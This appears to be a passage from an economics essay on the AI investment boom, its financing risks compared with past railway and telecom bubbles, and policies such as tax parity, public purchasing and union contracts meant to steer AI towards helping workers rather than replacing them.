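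Some of the workers would have other things to build. Baker notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers. Housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent annual rate in the third quarter, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) links the fall to data centres displacing home building. Lower interest rates after a bust would help builders go back to houses, but only if households still had the money and confidence to buy them.

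### Acemoglu's warning

Acemoglu told Bloomberg in October 2024 that he could imagine three outcomes. The excitement might fade gradually, or it might build for another year or so and end in a crash in technology shares. In the worst case, it might go on for years while companies cut jobs and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI without knowing what they would do with it, then struggled to rehire people when the technology disappointed them.

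Two years later, shares have not crashed. Klarna's and Commonwealth Bank's reversals are small examples of the worst case. Companies have mostly left jobs unfilled instead of dismissing people, so a later shortage of experienced staff is more likely than a rush to rehire.

Acemoglu's forecast implies that the boom can't pay off. In that forecast, AI saves an economy the size of America's about $200 billion a year after ten years. The data centres and chips bought in 2026 alone must earn roughly that much each year, and customers won't hand over everything they save. Selling worldwide helps the AI companies, but not enough to justify several years of such spending. The forecast now looks too low, so this is a better argument about what investors must believe than about what will happen. To justify the boom, they must expect gains of several percent and expect AI companies to capture a large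 part of them.

The Bank of England shares some of the doubt, and in July cited "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains", Taaffe-Maguire (2026) reported in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*. Their timing matters even if the gains are large, because chips bought in 2026 will be old by the time a slow firm has reorganised its work around them.

### The case that the boom is sound

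Customers are asking for more computing than the companies can supply. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 48 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Microsoft trimmed its capital spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

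By mid-2026 Amazon, Google and Microsoft had also signed contracts for nearly $1.7 trillion of future sales, more than twice as much as a year before. This backlog is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a large part of it must be promises from OpenAI and Anthropic, two young companies that can keep them only if their revenue continues to grow very quickly. Anthropic's commitments and the $750 billion that Parekh gives for OpenAI add up to about $1.65 trillion, though some of that is with other suppliers and the dates differ.

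A better argument is that the big borrowers are rich. Microsoft made $36.6 billion of profit in the third quarter and still returned $10.2 billion to shareholders. A company like that can lose a great deal on data centres without defaulting, and its losses would fall on shareholders, who can bear them more easily than a bank can. The smaller data-centre operators and the funds that lend to them are more vulnerable. The financial system has also coped with the scares so far. The Bank of England found that November's falls spread little to other markets.

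Defenders of the boom also argue that the assets would stay useful after a crash. Old chips probably hold their value well now because new ones are scarce. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after falling in earlier years. But the boom is causing the scarcity, and a bust would end it. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If such improvements are common, AI could become cheap enough to greatly increase demand, or the industry could end up with far more chips than it needs.

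### Railways and fibre

Earlier booms support the claim that overinvestment leaves useful assets behind, but they give much less support to the claim that crashes are therefore harmless. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s produced lines that carried passengers for generations, but many shareholders lost most of their money, and thousands of miles of track that Parliament had authorised were never built.

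The American railway boom after the Civil War produced track just as useful as Britain's, but it ended differently because it relied on debt. Jay Cooke's bank, which was financing the Northern Pacific Railway, failed in September 1873. A banking panic and years of high unemployment followed, and about a quarter of the country's railways went bankrupt.

The internet boom was closer in size to the present one. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, calculated that, before subtracting imports, spending on information technology added 0.81 percentage points to US growth in 2000, and AI-related spending added 0.97 points in the first three quarters of 2025. The Nasdaq fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002, but the recession of 2001 lasted only eight months. Shareholders had taken most of the losses on internet companies. The damage was greater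 in telecommunications, where firms had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Lucent, an equipment maker, had lent its customers billions of dollars to buy its products. When one customer, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost both the loans and the orders. Others later bought the unused fibre cheaply, and it carried the internet traffic of the following decade.

Workers waited longer than the short recession suggests. US employment did not get back to its early-2001 level until about the start of 2005.

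How a boom is financed therefore seems to affect the damage more than whether the technology proves useful. In 2024 the AI boom looked like the internet companies' half of the dot-com boom, with shareholders and profits paying for most of it. Since then it has moved towards the telecom half, with more bonds, more hidden commitments and more suppliers investing in their customers. It would also leave less behind. Cable in the ground can last for decades, but about two thirds of Google's technical spending goes on equipment that the company expects to replace after six years. A buyer of bankrupt data centres in 2030 would get valuable buildings, cooling and grid connections, along with a lot of ageing chips.

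### If the boom succeeds by automating

The boom could also pay off, with the revenue coming from lower wage bills or from extra sales. Suppose AI companies need $920 billion a year and American employers provide all of it by cutting their wage bills. In an economy of $30 trillion with a labour share of 60 percent, that is about 5 percent of all pay. Employers would want to keep some of the saving, and if they kept half, they would have to cut their wage bills by about 10 percent. In reality, foreign customers would provide part of the revenue. If AI companies' customers instead paid out of extra sales, as most of the firms Anthropic interviewed seemed to hope to do, the same revenue would require no cut in pay.

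Rice and Guerrini describe how AI could strain the financial system if it succeeds by automating work. If productivity rises and wages don't keep up, households find it harder to repay mortgages and other loans. Income shifts towards owners of capital, who spend less of it, so either demand weakens or households borrow more to keep spending. Governments may have to pay for income support and retraining at the same time. Banks could then suffer losses on loans to people who lost their jobs to AI, even if they had lent nothing to the AI industry.

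They add that automation could make large companies more dominant. Among the listed firms they studied, employment growth after adopting AI fell mainly in medium-sized firms, by about 1.9 points a year, with no measurable fall in large firms. The medium-sized adopters also took on more debt. If a few big companies end up with most of the profits, banks and funds will all be lending to and investing in the same ones.

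These mechanisms are still only possible. The measured employment effects are small, and nobody has shown that AI has made household loans riskier. The mechanisms also depend on the gains staying with the owners of capital. Further investment could raise wages in the long run, but households have to make mortgage payments every month in the meantime.

The two dangers can also come one after the other. Companies could hold back hiring for several years because they expect AI to do the work, while rising share prices and data-centre construction keep the economy growing. If AI then disappointed investors, the young people who had missed their first jobs would be looking for work in a recession.

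## Can firms or governments steer AI towards augmentation?

Employers partly determine whether workers lose out from the AI boom, because similar software can help or harm them depending on who builds it and how managers use it.

### Riders who could not phone the customer

The clearest example is the Chinese delivery app that phones customers for riders with impaired hearing. The rider picks a ready-made message or types one, and an AI voice passes it on to the customer. *Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) compared these riders with others on the platform, one of China's two main ones, before and after it introduced the tool.

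The platform pays all riders the same rate per delivery. Before the tool was introduced, hearing-impaired riders earned 10 percent less per hour than other riders, mostly because they were slower at the customer's door. Fines for bad ratings accounted for about a tenth of the difference. Chen and Hoffman reported these results in a Hoover Institution interview, *AI For Hearing-Impaired Workers* (2026).

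| Gap between hearing-impaired and other riders | Share the tool closed |
|---|---|
| Seriously late deliveries | All |
| Speed at the customer's end | About three quarters |
| Bad ratings | About two thirds |
| Hourly pay | About one third |

For every $100 that other riders earned, hearing-impaired riders working the same hours earned $90 before the tool was introduced and a little over $93 afterward. Acemoglu and colleagues described a larger effect, writing that the ratings gap had closed completely. They also dated the tool to 2024, but the platform introduced it in mid-2022. The comparison is a good one because both groups of riders faced the same customers and pay rules. The platform supplied the data and had earlier paid one of the economists for unrelated work.

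The platform built the tool without any government asking for it. Hearing-impaired riders were already more profitable for the platform than other riders, because they worked longer hours and were 41 percent less likely to leave. The tool made them even more profitable, and the rival platform soon copied it. Hoffman told the Hoover Institution that the best policy in this case might be for the government to do relatively little. He saw a stronger case for intervention with rarer disabilities, where too few workers would use a tool for the employer to recover the cost of building it. Chen added that, unlike many employers, a delivery platform already has engineers who can build such tools.

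### Patent examiners with a search tool and a quota

The AI search tools at the US patent office have turned out less well. Acemoglu and colleagues' tentative approval depended on examiners using the saved time to investigate more thoroughly, but the office sets the workload, so examiners never had the main say in how that time was used.

GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2025 that patent examiners get an average of about 20 hours per application and spend about 40 percent of their time looking for earlier inventions. They can earn bonuses for volume and speed but not for quality. If AI halved the search time, it would save four of the 20 hours. Examiners could spend those hours on harder comparisons, or the patent office could ask them to review 25 percent more applications.

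The office has leaned towards asking more of its examiners. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, describes how it tackled a backlog of 838,000 unexamined applications by requiring more reviews from each examiner, cutting training and expanding AI search. By August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000, but applicants were waiting 11 percent longer for a final decision than in January 2025. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025, and the examiners' union and former officials thought the heavier workload could keep departures high. AI search was only one of several changes, so the departures can't be attributed to it. Rather than using AI to shrink, the office planned in March 2026 to hire about 900 examiners that fiscal year and 1,100 the next, according to Robertson (2026), in *USPTO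 rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up*.

The way the office built the tools also made a good outcome less likely. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the developers did not consult examiners before building them. The office had spent about $71.5 million on AI search by July 2024, but it tracked only how many examiners used the tool, not whether their searches improved. In the auditors' survey, 40 percent of users were satisfied with one of the tool's two features and 36 percent with the other, although only a fifth of examiners replied.

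When the patent office (USPTO) introduced the second feature, Similarity Search, it presented the tool as an addition to examiners' other search methods. In October 2025 it made the feature compulsory for most applications (Hanlon 2025, *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP*). The satisfaction figures suggest that examiners now want something different from AI than their managers do. The next step is AI agents. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, says they could cut the review process to a year "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). That would improve examiners' jobs if their quotas leave time for the calls.

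The cleaners' assistant and Amazon's Flex app look technically alike, but they differ for a similar reason. A start-up built the assistant with its first customer, a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities and so wanted its staff to become more independent. The feature most open to misuse is the camera check, which compares the work with the contract and sends the cleaner back to fix what is missing.

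### Five ways to change the incentives

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies. Four mostly support the others: hiring AI experts into government, funding research, awarding prizes, and loosening the licensing rules that stop nurses, for example, from doing some of doctors' work. The other five would change what employers or developers gain from automating.

**Public purchasing.** Governments pay for 43 percent of American health care and 92 percent of school spending, so they can decide what kinds of AI are worth buying for hospitals and schools. For example, Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, could pay for care that nurse practitioners deliver with the help of an AI tool. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all in under a decade. This is good evidence that public money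 can make hospitals adopt a technology, but much weaker evidence that the result will suit staff, since doctors have complained ever since about the time the records take. The patent office, also a public buyer, didn't define what it wanted its tool to achieve.

Firms pay much more tax when they hire people than when they buy software or machines. Acemoglu and colleagues propose taxing both at the same rate, which would remove one reason to automate when a machine is barely better than a worker.

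**Competition policy.** Stricter merger control and action against predatory pricing would give start-ups more reason to build things the large AI companies don't want to buy. This is probably the least certain of the five, since concentration alone does not favour automation. The evidence on delivery riders offers some support for it, because the second platform copied the calling tool while competing with the first.

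Unions and other groups could help write the rules for AI at work, since workers often know which parts of their jobs are worth automating. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest updating health and safety regulation to limit untested systems and intrusive monitoring.

**Rights over recorded expertise.** Firms can train AI on recordings of their best employees, which makes those employees easier to replace. If employees had a legal claim to the recordings, the firm would have to pay for them. But an individual right might be worth very little. Suppose a firm has 100 insurance adjusters and needs the recordings of any ten to train its model. If one of those ten asks for a high price, the firm can turn to one of the other 90, so the price falls towards zero. The right becomes valuable only if the adjusters bargain together.

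The licensing proposal doesn't fit well with the rest. Letting nurses do more of doctors' work would be good for patients and nurses, but it would make doctors' expertise less scarce. The same three economists decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker because it made taxi drivers' expertise less scarce.

At the launch of his paper with Autor, Acemoglu said that leaving governments to steer AI towards augmentation alone would not work and that researchers inside the industry would have to change their priorities, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026). Autor spoke of steering AI only "modestly".

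### An employee and software at the same price

Suppose a firm can either pay an employee $60,000 a year or buy a $60,000 licence for software that does the same work. The employee is single, has no children and takes the standard deduction. Federal tax rates for 2026 give the following result.

| | Employee | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or licence | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Employer's payroll taxes | $4,632 | $0 |
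| **Cost to the firm** | **$64,632** | **$60,000** |
| Employee's payroll taxes | $4,590 | |
| Employee's income tax | $5,020 | |
| **What the employee takes home** | **$50,390** | |

The firm deducts either cost from its taxable profit, so the 21 percent corporate tax does not favour one over the other. The payroll taxes alone make the employee $4,632 more expensive. Altogether, federal taxes take about 22 percent of what the firm spends on the employee, and most states' income taxes add to that.

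The gap can lead firms to automate even when doing so leaves the economy worse off. Suppose the employee has no other job to go to and would do this one for anything above $50,000 after tax. If the software costs $58,000, the firm saves about $6,600 by buying it, but the work now costs the economy $58,000 when the employee would have done it for $50,000.

The comparison overstates the gap somewhat. Payroll taxes entitle the employee to a pension and health cover in old age, so part of them is deferred pay. The software company also pays tax on its own staff and profits.

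Machines that a firm buys outright get a further advantage, because the firm can deduct the whole price in the first year. On $100,000 of equipment, that saves $21,000 of tax at once. If the firm had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the saving would be worth about $18,100 today at an 8 percent interest rate. Most businesses rent AI by the month and deduct the fee as they go, as they do wages, so this rule mainly helps the companies that own the chips.

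In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that taxes across the US economy took 25.5 to 33.5 percent of labour income but only about 5 percent of the income from equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. They calculated that the best possible mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4 percent and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. The employment gain would be large for a tax reform, but the rise in the labour share is small next to its decline in recent decades.

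The tax act of July 2025 roughly restored the gap they measured. The 2017 act let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, but the share they could deduct this way began to shrink in 2023 and was down to 40 percent at the start of 2025. The 2025 act permanently restored the full deduction, so the gap is wider than in 2024 and about the same as in 2018–2022. It also helped labour a little by letting firms once again immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States, which is mostly programmers' pay, and by giving workers temporary tax deductions for tips and overtime.

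### What unions and legislators have tried

The best-known attempt to steer AI by contract came out of the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so a studio could have saved money by having software produce a rough draft and hiring a writer to fix it. The contract removed that saving by not counting AI text as source material, so a writer given such text got the same fee and credit as one starting from scratch. Studios had to disclose any AI text they gave writers and could not make them use AI, but writers could use it if the studio agreed.

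This is close to what Acemoglu and colleagues want, because it made replacing writers unprofitable but left the tool available to them. Nobody had to decide whether a particular product was pro-worker. But it did nothing to make studios commission as many scripts as before.

Other unions have gone after different parts of the problem:

- In November 2023 the Culinary Union in Las Vegas won notice of up to six months before casinos bring in technology that affects jobs, free training on it, and $2,000 of severance for every year worked if it costs someone their job. For a housekeeper with ten years' service, that is a one-off charge of $20,000 on automating.
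- The dockworkers' contract for East and Gulf Coast ports, ratified in February 2025, kept out fully automated equipment for six years. This protects the dockers most directly and leaves least room for machines that would be worth having.
- Video-game performers won a contract in July 2025 that requires consent and payment for digital replicas of them. It is a working version of the right over recorded expertise, in a trade where each recording belongs to an identifiable person.

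Union contract clauses on AI can be enforceable. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news company Politico had broken its union contract by launching AI products without the promised notice and human oversight. But few private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and the young people who seem to be losing most from AI have not been hired yet, so no union bargains for them.

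Legislators have done less. The July 2025 act extended Pell grants, the main federal aid for poorer students, to job-training courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026. That helps workers pay for retraining but gives employers no reason to train them. Congress has not taxed automation, though staff of Senator Bernie Sanders recommended a "robot tax" in an October 2025 report. The following month, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would make large employers report layoffs due to AI, which would at least improve the data. California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

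In 2017, South Korea cut an existing tax break for firms that invest in automation by up to two percentage points. This is often called the first robot tax, although it was not a new tax. Reducing the tax break was a sensible way to begin because the law already defined which machines qualified.

### Can officials tell which tools will augment?

Gans doubts that anyone can say in advance what pro-worker AI is, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it is hard to target such work "in the abstract". They propose choosing sectors where the opportunities are obvious and using prizes, so that officials describe a result and competing firms look for a way to reach it. A health agency could offer a prize for a tool that lets nurse practitioners diagnose a set of conditions as accurately as specialists. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that most entrants would fail, and they aren't sure American politics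 would tolerate that.

The reply works better for some policies than for others. Purchasing and grants require officials to distinguish tools that augment workers from tools that replace them, while equal taxes, competition policy and union bargaining do not. The patent office's experience suggests that even an agency buying a tool for its own staff can get this distinction wrong. The policies that don't depend on it therefore look like a safer place for a government to start.

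### Would it cost too much productivity?

Economists have generally advised governments not to tax the machines and materials that firms use, because such taxes, including a tax on automation, push firms into more expensive ways of making the same thing.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo reply that the present tax code already distorts the choice in favour of machines, so equalising the rates would remove a distortion. They add that a tax mainly discourages automation that was barely worthwhile. In the example above, a 10 percent tax on software would change the firm's decision only if the software cost between about $58,800 and $64,600. Software that did the job for $20,000 would cost $22,000 with the tax and still be much the cheaper option.

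I find that convincing for software that replaces someone outright, but the same subscription can replace one firm's clerk and help another's, and a tax collector cannot tell the two uses apart. A tax on AI would therefore fall on augmentation too. Cutting payroll taxes avoids this problem but is expensive. Those taxes pay for pensions and health care and raise about $1.7 trillion a year at a combined rate of 15.3 percent, so each percentage point cut would cost roughly $110 billion a year.

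### Would it be cheaper to compensate the losers?

Caselli and Manning would let firms automate freely, tax the winners and compensate the losers. Whether that beats steering depends on how good the technology is. In the earlier example of the $36-an-hour worker, an employer who buys the $20 machine could make up the worker's whole $6 loss and still come out ahead, so blocking that machine would be a mistake. The $33 machine saves too little to cover the loss, so the firm and the worker together would do better if the firm kept the worker. As AI improves, more machines will save enough to cover workers' losses, and the case for compensation will get stronger.

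The workers who lose out must actually be compensated, though, and taxing the winners has drawbacks of its own. Economists who take this into account tend to favour a small tax on robots. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put the best rate at 1 to 3.7 percent. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles conclude that a government should tax robots only while today's routine workers are still in the labour force, because those workers chose their occupations before the robots came and younger people can choose differently.

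That reasoning fits AI badly so far, since payroll records show experienced workers doing well and beginners falling behind. Beginners lack employers with a reason to train them, and neither a robot tax nor a cheque provides one. Making young people cheaper to employ would be a more direct remedy. From 2007, Sweden roughly halved the payroll tax on workers aged 26 or under. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found in 2019 that the cut raised young people's employment rate by two to three percentage points. But most of the gain came from fewer young people leaving their jobs, whereas the weakness in AI-exposed occupations is in hiring.
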